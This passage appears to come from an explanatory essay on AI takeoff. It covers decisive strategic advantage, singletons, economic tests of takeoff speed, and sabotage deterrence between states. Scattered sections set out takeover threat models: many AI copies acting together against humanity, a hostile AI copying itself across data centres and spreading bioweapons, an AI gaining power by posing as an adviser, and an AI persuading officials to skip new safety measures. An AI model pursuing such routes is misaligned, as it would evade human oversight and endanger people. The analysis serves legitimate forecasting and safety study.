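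The policy allows this because its first condition covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. This makes sense for a safety policy, since precautions take time to put in place. But two companies progressing at the same speed could be on opposite sides of the threshold if one were more optimistic about its next model. The November decision is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of a particular date on which its research doubled in speed.

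Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration could help other developers speed up too.

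Companies might be more willing to publish a measure that reveals less about their methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen. On a logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. He expects perplexity to remain informative after models have mastered today's benchmarks.

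If companies regularly published their models' perplexity on the same documents, outsiders could see whether progress was speeding up. To attribute a speedup to AI, they would also need to know how much computing power each company had used. Even then, they couldn't tell how well a company would do without its human researchers.

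## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and does it require superintelligence?

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as having "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The party with the advantage could be an AI, a company, a country or a group of allies. Some writers care more about when one party gains this advantage than about how capable AI becomes, because an AI company can double the pace of its research without gaining power over anyone if its rivals double theirs too.

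A project can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a project that could take over the world but chooses instead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

This makes the threshold hard to observe. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it isn't clear that it could have conquered the world. In the discussion beneath Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant argues that it could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its factories to Germany, and that its air defences might have stopped the bombers. Nobody can settle the question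 because the United States never tried. With AI too, outsiders could only estimate whether a takeover would succeed until somebody attempted one.

### Power relative to rivals

Whether a strategic advantage is decisive depends on how strong the opposition is. Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) point out in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the term that a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

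Kokotajlo illustrates this by giving countries Elo ratings, as if they were chess players. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world had been in 1910, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning a war. But he puts Germany and its allies in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which by the standard formula gives them a 15% chance. The German army would have had a decisive strategic advantage in 1910, but not in its own time.

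No level of intelligence guarantees a decisive strategic advantage. If two countries had equally capable superintelligences, neither could count on defeating the other. An AI no smarter than a person might have the advantage if its opponents were weak enough.

Bostrom defined an AI's "superpowers" similarly, as skills that substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the reading-group notes, lists six: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. An AI with one superpower might use it to acquire the others, so it could start out superhuman in a single field. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself better social skills.

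No AI, company or country has a decisive strategic advantage in 2026, if only because several countries could respond to an attempted takeover with nuclear weapons. The second condition in Sanders and Casar's bill, the ability to carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", is close to a decisive strategic advantage. But the bill applies this condition only to AI systems, while Bostrom's definition also covers the people who control them.

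### From advantage to singleton

A party that used its advantage successfully could create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and must have effective control over major features of its territory, such as taxation.

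A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Countries might therefore create one by treaty, without any of them first gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A country that had such an advantage might also decline to use it, and then no singleton would form.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He thought better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help one form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder it. A singleton that could detect and stop every challenger might last forever. If it was a bad one, that would be a serious problem, because there would be no outside state to invade it, compete with it or take in its refugees.

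The formation of a singleton would be easier to recognise than a decisive strategic advantage, because it would actually change who governs the world. But it is a poor endpoint for an AI takeoff, since it could happen long after superintelligence or without any AI.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Bostrom argued that if one machine reached strong superintelligence months before any other, it might have enough time to deal with potential competitors and establish a singleton. The argument depends on how quickly AI is improving, because a lead of a few months is worth much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If a rival follows the same path as the leader but starts later, then

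Leader's ability / rival's ability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.4 | 13.3 years |
| four months | 2.8 | 4.4 years |
| month | 64 | 1.1 years |

The last column uses an estimate from the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 7* that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. If productivity rises in proportion to ability, a six-month lead isn't nearly enough for such a team, even when ability doubles every month. A government that already controls a large share of the world's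 resources would need a much smaller gain.

If the leader's lead in time is fixed, steady exponential growth keeps the ratio of its ability to the rival's constant. When ability doubles every four months, for example, a leader who is six months ahead stays 2.8 times as capable as the rival. The ratio grows only if the doublings get faster, as they would in an intelligence explosion. In the table, a leader who kept a six-month lead while the doubling time fell from a year to a month would go from 1.4 times as capable as the rival to 64 times.

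The leader's percentage advantage could also shrink. If self-improvement gets harder in the way Benthall suggests, ability eventually rises by the same amount each year. Suppose it rises by two units a year, so that a six-month lead is always a lead of one unit. The leader might have 11 units to the rival's 10 at first, a 10% advantage, and later 101 to 100, a 1% advantage.

The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that greater ability brings greater power, but either assumption could be wrong. For example, a leader 64 times as good at writing software might still have no more tanks than its rival.

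Many people in the AI industry nevertheless take the argument seriously. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and collect statements of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

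Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It's too early to judge that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing for the lead.

### Can a slow takeoff do it?

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argues that a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require a fast takeoff. He starts from Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A single warship of a new type could sometimes defeat an entire fleet of the old type. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead, and leads of that length are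 fairly common in technology.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, which Kokotajlo attributed to the difficulty of keeping secrets across a whole economy. Britain tried to keep its machines secret, but people smuggled blueprints and expertise out of the country. He thought an AI project could keep its secrets better because it has fewer people and would need to keep them for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world, even in this relatively slow takeoff.

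He later found a serious mistake in the argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, they need a year to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals need only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

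Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The calculation in the table describes this case. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind. The wind represents published research, which helps everyone at once.

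This correction removes much of the support for a takeover in a slow takeoff. If the leader produces only a small share of all progress, Kokotajlo now thinks that keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. He still thinks a decisive advantage is possible if progress is concentrated. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

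Whether a lead in AI is decisive also depends on the size of the leader. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced AI. Most of the company's power would then come from the state.

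### An army of ordinary minds

The strongest reason to think human-level AI might be enough is that computers can run many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thought the copies could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, even if they were no cleverer than people.

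The number of copies depends on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run one:

Number of copies for a year = operations used in training / operations needed to run one copy for a year

Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy uses 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. With the same amount of computation, the developer could run about 320 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, it could run only 3.2 million, roughly the population of a large city.

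Several hundred million human-level AIs would fall far short of strong superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 sense, since they couldn't do as much thinking as all of humanity. They might still take over, because they could all pursue one plan while humanity remained divided. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how even one hostile AI might steal money online, copy itself to many data centres, and hack robots to spread biological weapons.

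However, the copies would start in somebody else's data centres. They would have to gain control of enough computers, power stations and factories before anyone stopped them. Their opponents would probably also have AI, unless every copy in the world had joined the same side. Karnofsky's argument shows that no single AI has to be superintelligent, but it depends on most of them acting together.

History has examples of small groups conquering large ones without being more intelligent. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 7*, one participant mentions Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others object that the Spanish were also lucky. European diseases killed many of their opponents, and many local people joined the Spanish against the existing rulers.

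Kokotajlo answers that an AI could find human allies too. It might pose as an adviser to one side in a war and be in charge by the time the war ended. This is a fair reply, but disease is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the Spanish carried it by accident and would have had a much harder fight without it.

### Thresholds that are easier to reach

An AI could do terrible damage without being able to rule the world. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala considers an AI that destroys human civilisation and is itself destroyed in the process. That AI would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it wouldn't have survived to dominate the world. Sotala therefore proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and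 kill at least 10 million people.

A major strategic advantage clearly doesn't require superintelligence. An AI might gain one by helping to design a dangerous virus, even if it was bad at most other things. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading models without safeguards against biological weapons already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. Those scores don't prove that a model could get a weapon made, but they are a good reason to design warning systems that trigger before superintelligence. A major strategic advantage would be a confusing endpoint for a takeoff, though, because it could come before AI reached human level.

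Hendrycks and colleagues call an intermediate level of power "subnuclear dominance". A country that had it could overpower others in most conflicts, perhaps with cyberweapons that wreck critical infrastructure or with much better drones, but it couldn't prevent nuclear retaliation. A "strategic monopoly" removes that limit and gives one country complete control. To achieve this, a country might have to find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that hardly anything could get through. The United States tried to develop such a defence in the 1980s and failed. AI might succeed, but nuclear weapons make the threshold for world domination much higher than it was for Cortés.

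Bostrom's lowest threshold, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, ignores opponents. *Superintelligence 8* explains that a set of abilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and careful about risks to its survival, and "singleton" here means that it has no opponents or internal conflicts.

This threshold seems to be quite low. Bostrom thought human intelligence was enough to meet it, and that some sets of skills that are strong in only a few areas were also enough. With no rivals and unlimited patience, a civilisation could take a million years to develop the technology it needed. An AI could therefore exceed the threshold while having no chance against humanity today. But if it defeated its opponents, perhaps by luck, it wouldn't necessarily need greater intelligence to keep expanding.

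| Threshold | What it requires | Must the party overcome its rivals? | Could AI reach it before superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major strategic advantage | posing a catastrophic risk | no | yes |
| Subnuclear dominance | winning most conflicts short of nuclear war | partly | probably |
| Decisive strategic advantage | complete world domination | yes | possibly, with many copies or weak rivals |
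| Wise-singleton sustainability threshold | eventual expansion through much of the universe | no, it assumes there are none | yes |

### Does intelligence bring power?

Even a superintelligence might not be able to take over the world. Bostrom argued that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains, so a much larger improvement could bring enormous power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had already grown much more before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the one between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but don't control what mice do.

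The elephant example does show that a species can be intelligent without being powerful. Elephants can't accumulate knowledge and turn it into tools, an ability that AI Impacts also considers a possible reason for human success. One participant in the discussion says that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but very little of our power. Another answers that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

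An AI wouldn't have to repeat this history, because it can learn from what people have already written. That is the best reply to Davis, but it is incomplete. If knowledge and tools made humans powerful, an AI that only matched humanity's knowledge would have no advantage over people who already had the tools. It would have to invent better tools and get somebody to build them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans gained it mainly through technology, since our biology has hardly changed. They think people can use more capable AI to increase their own power, and should focus on preventing AI systems from gaining too much of it.

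This advice might be difficult to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will fall behind. No AI would have to seize power, since people would give it away through many decisions that looked sensible. But if they divided it among many AIs, perhaps none would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

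A superhuman skill can also lose its value once other people react. One participant in the discussion imagines an AI that trades shares so well that it acquires much of the world's wealth. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets first, or make buyers come to the trading floor and sign paper contracts. The AI's wealth depends on property rights, which its opponents can change. An AI that was best at making weapons would have less of this problem.

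For this reason, it helps to examine particular routes to power instead of asking whether intelligence brings power in general. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes questions about each route, including which materials it needs, what could counter it, and how long someone would have to control the AI. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A rogue employee might be able to use a route that takes a few hours, but probably only a government or a very large company could use one that takes years of building factories.

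### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy became much larger than all others combined. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined this possibility in 2025 and called its conclusions tentative.

When economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AI could change this if it does both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth might keep getting faster. Most economists don't expect such a large acceleration. If it did happen, larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought uses the equation

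Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose that two blocs don't trade with each other, that one starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and that the equation would make the larger bloc's output infinite after 30 years:

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
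|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Physical limits would stop growth before it became infinite, but the larger bloc could already dominate by then. That bloc takes 15 years to increase its share by seven percentage points, but less than three years to go from 86% to 98%.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To win this way, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Forethought estimates that the United States alone could reach about 70% if AI gave it a boost similar to the one the Industrial Revolution gave Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so Forethought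 presumably multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

A country that stopped trading would also lose access to essential goods, such as advanced computer chips, which no country can make entirely by itself. Forethought thinks a determined leading country might reduce trade gradually, or might accept a temporary loss of output, especially if its economy was doubling every year or faster.

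The more serious problem is that other countries can copy the leader. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones because they could adopt technology that already existed. According to RAND, some people expect rivals to imitate the leader in AGI until its advantage wears away, as happened with earlier technologies, while others think AGI could let a leader entrench itself permanently.

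Forethought expects a lot of copying by default, because American AI would be most valuable if it could work with factories and workers in other countries. American companies might compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, who would use it to build the new robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money. It would also be hard to stop another country from buying a robot and taking it apart to copy it.

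A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets will be easier to keep once AI does all the research, because no human employee would know anything important and a foreign government couldn't place a human spy among AI researchers. The commenter thinks that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks from laboratories, but secrets could still leak through products that the country sells abroad.

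Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a coalition is most likely to make that effort. The United States and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or China might lead a coalition of its own. Members would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

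A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be far richer than any other. Other countries that expected this would have a strong reason to claim their own share before the gap became too large.

### Could one company?

A company would have a much harder time. Forethought imagines that one AI company gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI and then tries to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world has. It puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. Suppose that the company starts with $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before another company catches up. If its equipment can build copies of itself and doubles every month, it will be worth

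$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Forethought originally estimated that the equipment would double once a year in the period soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible, because the company might first use AI to make its AI much better, but Forethought still thinks the plan is unlikely to work.

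The company would also need the government not to intervene. Christiano wrote in 2014 that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors. But a factory that makes millions of robots is easy to see, and a government would have an obvious national security reason to take it over.

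The need for physical production is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a company with little besides clever software could take over within days. It is a weaker objection to a takeover by a country that already has factories and an army. It doesn't rule out a takeover by an AI that persuades or tricks the people who control factories and armies into using them on its behalf.

### Deterrence by sabotage

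Rivals may act before they know whether a country's lead is decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to a strategic monopoly would frighten its rivals whether or not it could control its AI, because they would lose either way. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every country expects this, none can safely make an open attempt at world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the cold-war doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the leading powers' position.

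A rival could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage a model's training so that the finished AI performs badly. It could next launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. If those failed, it might bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Putting the computers underground would offer limited protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building there would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage, and rivals would have years to disrupt construction.

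If this is right, superintelligence might not bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader would never get to finish building it. A country doesn't yet have complete power over its rivals if they can disable its AI project, however far ahead its models are.

But the threat works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, but not a better algorithm running in an old one. If the last part of a takeoff lasted only a few weeks, rivals would have to act on earlier and much less certain evidence. And sabotage might only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a data centre without revealing its secrets, so that countries needn't rely on spies. They also want governments to agree on how to respond at each stage, and to keep data centres away from cities in case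 of an attack.

Deterrence could also fail because each side fears being second. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the first country to get superintelligence would have a strong incentive to use it right away, and that a country about to come second would have a strong incentive to do something drastic before then. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. If China's leaders expected the United States to get superintelligence three months before them, they might consider bombing American data centres. They would be acting on what they expected American AI to become, so a war could start before anyone had superintelligence, and even if the American project was going to fail.

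## Should takeoff be measured by its effects on the economy or by independence from humans?

Economic growth and the amount of work that machines do are easier to observe than an AI's intelligence or a country's lead over its rivals. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, and a lead may stay uncertain until somebody tests it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) compiles the definitions that existed at the time, several of which use economic measures and don't mention human level or superintelligence.

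His survey also explains why Robin Hanson's position confuses people. Hanson rejects a takeoff in which one AI project outpaces the rest of the world, so others often call his view "slow". But he thinks that computer emulations of human brains could make the world economy double in months.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano proposed the best-known economic test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins, so the final burst of growth can't count towards both.

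Converting doubling times into annual growth shows how extreme even the slow version is:

| Output doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly the current pace) | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Two invented histories show how the test works. Both reach 100% growth in the same year:

| Year | Growth in history A | Growth in history B |
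|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 30% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In history A, output grows 2.4-fold over years 2 to 5, so the takeoff is slow. In history B, it grows 1.7-fold over the same years, so the takeoff is fast. People in history B would still have a year of 40% growth as a warning.

Christiano chose output because he considers it a good indicator of the other effects of powerful AI, including military ones. He expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. So somebody should build AI that can produce perhaps 50% growth before anyone builds AI that can produce 100%, probably years before. If he is right, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive.

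Kokotajlo looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense by searching estimates of world output for any doubling that didn't follow an earlier doubling in four times as many years or fewer. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

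### How fast can AI's output grow?

AI could improve steadily for years and still fail the economic test for a slow takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows very quickly, it hardly affects the size of the whole economy until just before it makes up most of it.

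A reply, evidently from Christiano himself, works out where the boundary lies. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, then

Total output = AI output + human output

Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output grows by a constant factor. The result depends on that factor:

| AI output each year | AI's share when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
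|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times the last | 66% | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3 times the last | 49% | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4 times the last | 33% | 1.7-fold | fast |

The boundary is at a factor of about 3.2. The reply says AI's output was then growing more than threefold a year, but lists reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the simple model implies. One is that people and AI can produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Another participant expects this effect to be negligible.

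Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% probability, but in the reply he raises this to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on cases close to the boundary. He also concedes that some reasonable ways of measuring output might show a fast takeoff while others show a slow one, depending on how much they value AI research. The growth rates are more informative than the label, since a small change in growth or in how output is measured can change which label applies.

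### Transformative AI and "no takeoff"

Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" also defines AI by its effects rather than by comparison with human minds. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) gives his definition as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but over a much shorter time. Cotra has used a more exact version, which is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The economy now grows about 3% a year, so it would have to grow about 30% a year.

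Whether AI could do this is an open question in economics. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI plausibly could if it can broadly replace human labour. Economies normally can't add workers as fast as they add machines, but they could if the workers were AIs. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out such growth.

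Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the opposite view, that growth never reaches a very high level, perhaps 30% in a year, even after people develop advanced AI. One reason to believe this is that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet. Superintelligent computers could still exist under this view.

But "no takeoff" can also mean that output never doubles in a single year, which is a much weaker claim. An economy that grew by 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. The AI driving that growth would be transformative by Cotra's definition, but the one-year doubling in Christiano's test would never happen.

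Neither of his doublings has happened yet. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that in 2026 the economic effects of AI remained "muted", even though GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks. The benchmark may leave out important parts of jobs, or employers may take a long time to reorganise, and output figures alone can't distinguish these explanations.

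### How much of the economy does AI run?

In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposes measuring takeoff by the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Takeoff could start when that share reaches 10% and end when it reaches 90%. He objects to using human-level AI as the starting point because AI's abilities are so uneven that it would match people at every task only at the end of the transition.

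Ordinary software doesn't count towards the share, because the AI has to make decisions autonomously in some relevant sense. That makes the share hard to calculate. If a doctor and an AI diagnose a patient together, nobody can say exactly how much of the fee to credit to each. Baumann accepts this difficulty but thinks people can still make reasonable estimates.

The measure can be connected to Christiano's test. When AI's share of output rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio of its output to all other output rises 81-fold, from one ninth to nine. This takes exactly four years if the ratio triples each year, and about 6.3 years if it doubles each year.

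Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. He says takeoff starts when AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks.

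Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but he chose it because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Labour earns about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating 20% of labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He considered measuring takeoff from 5% to 30% economic growth instead, which would be easier to observe, but decided against it because bottlenecks could delay AI's effect on output long after its abilities had exploded.

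To estimate how long takeoff would last, he divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) developers need to train the final system than the first one. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. Human investment alone would cover about half a factor of ten a year, which gives

4 / 0.5 = 8 years

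AI would also speed up research and investment along the way. When Davidson includes this and the uncertainty in his other assumptions, his median falls to about three years. His 10th and 90th percentiles are about four months and 20 years.

Davidson's takeoff ends with AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks, close to where Bostrom's begins. He expects superintelligence to follow in less than a year. His three years and Bostrom's "moderate" takeoff therefore cover different periods.

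### Can the economy lag behind?

Kokotajlo thinks economic output is an overrated measure of takeoff. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks it will probably come before growth accelerates. He argues that advances in AI cause both events, but that the two may require different AI abilities and may take different amounts of time to happen once AI has those abilities.

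For AI to speed up economic growth, it must be able to replace millions of workers cheaply, and companies must design products, build factories and win customers from established firms. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace shop assistants, but it could still be worth the money as an adviser to a political faction. An AI trying to avoid new safety measures might only have to persuade officials that the existing ones were good enough. Governments could also keep their best systems to themselves, and those systems would then never contribute to ordinary production.

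The reverse is possible too, and Kokotajlo admits that his arguments aren't conclusive. He describes a government that suddenly builds a human-level AI by requisitioning the country's computing centres. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it barely affects the economy at first, but it neutralises its opponents. Cheaper versions then spread slowly enough for economic output to double over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, although people had almost no time to react when it mattered.

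Kokotajlo points to European colonialism as a historical comparison. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. One critic replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

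Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation of AI could affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. The argument is plausible for software, which a company can offer to millions of customers at once, but less convincing for robots or new drugs.

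Output has another weakness as a measure of technology. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy ten times cheaper, the other half stays the same price, and people keep buying both in the same proportions. Their money goes 1.8 times as far. If AI instead makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, their money goes only twice as far. The enormous difference in technology has little effect on output because the unchanged half accounts for nearly all the cost.

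Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower if smaller failures give people a chance to learn, if many people are worried about AI, and if several projects with different kinds of system are competing. He also asks whether the world has already become strange. This definition is much closer to what he cares about, but nobody could use it to settle a bet.

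### How much time do people have?

Most definitions measure takeoff in calendar time, though what people can do in a year may change. Baumann suggests two alternatives. "Economic time" measures economic growth, with each doubling of the economy counting as about 20 years. "Political time" measures how much the relative power of people, institutions and values changes, compared with an average year today.

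If human output stays constant while AI goes from 10% of the economy to 90%, total output grows ninefold, or by about 3.2 doublings. That is 63 years of economic time, but it takes only four calendar years if AI output triples each year.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful AI safety work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI tools made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, six months would allow as much work as 50 years at today's pace. The post gives counting safety papers and adding up people's output over the period as examples of what a proper measure might look like. A commenter objects that people's productivity can change dramatically in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War, and that nobody knows how much work is needed to make AI safe. Even an accurate forecast of the amount of work would therefore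 not show whether it was enough.

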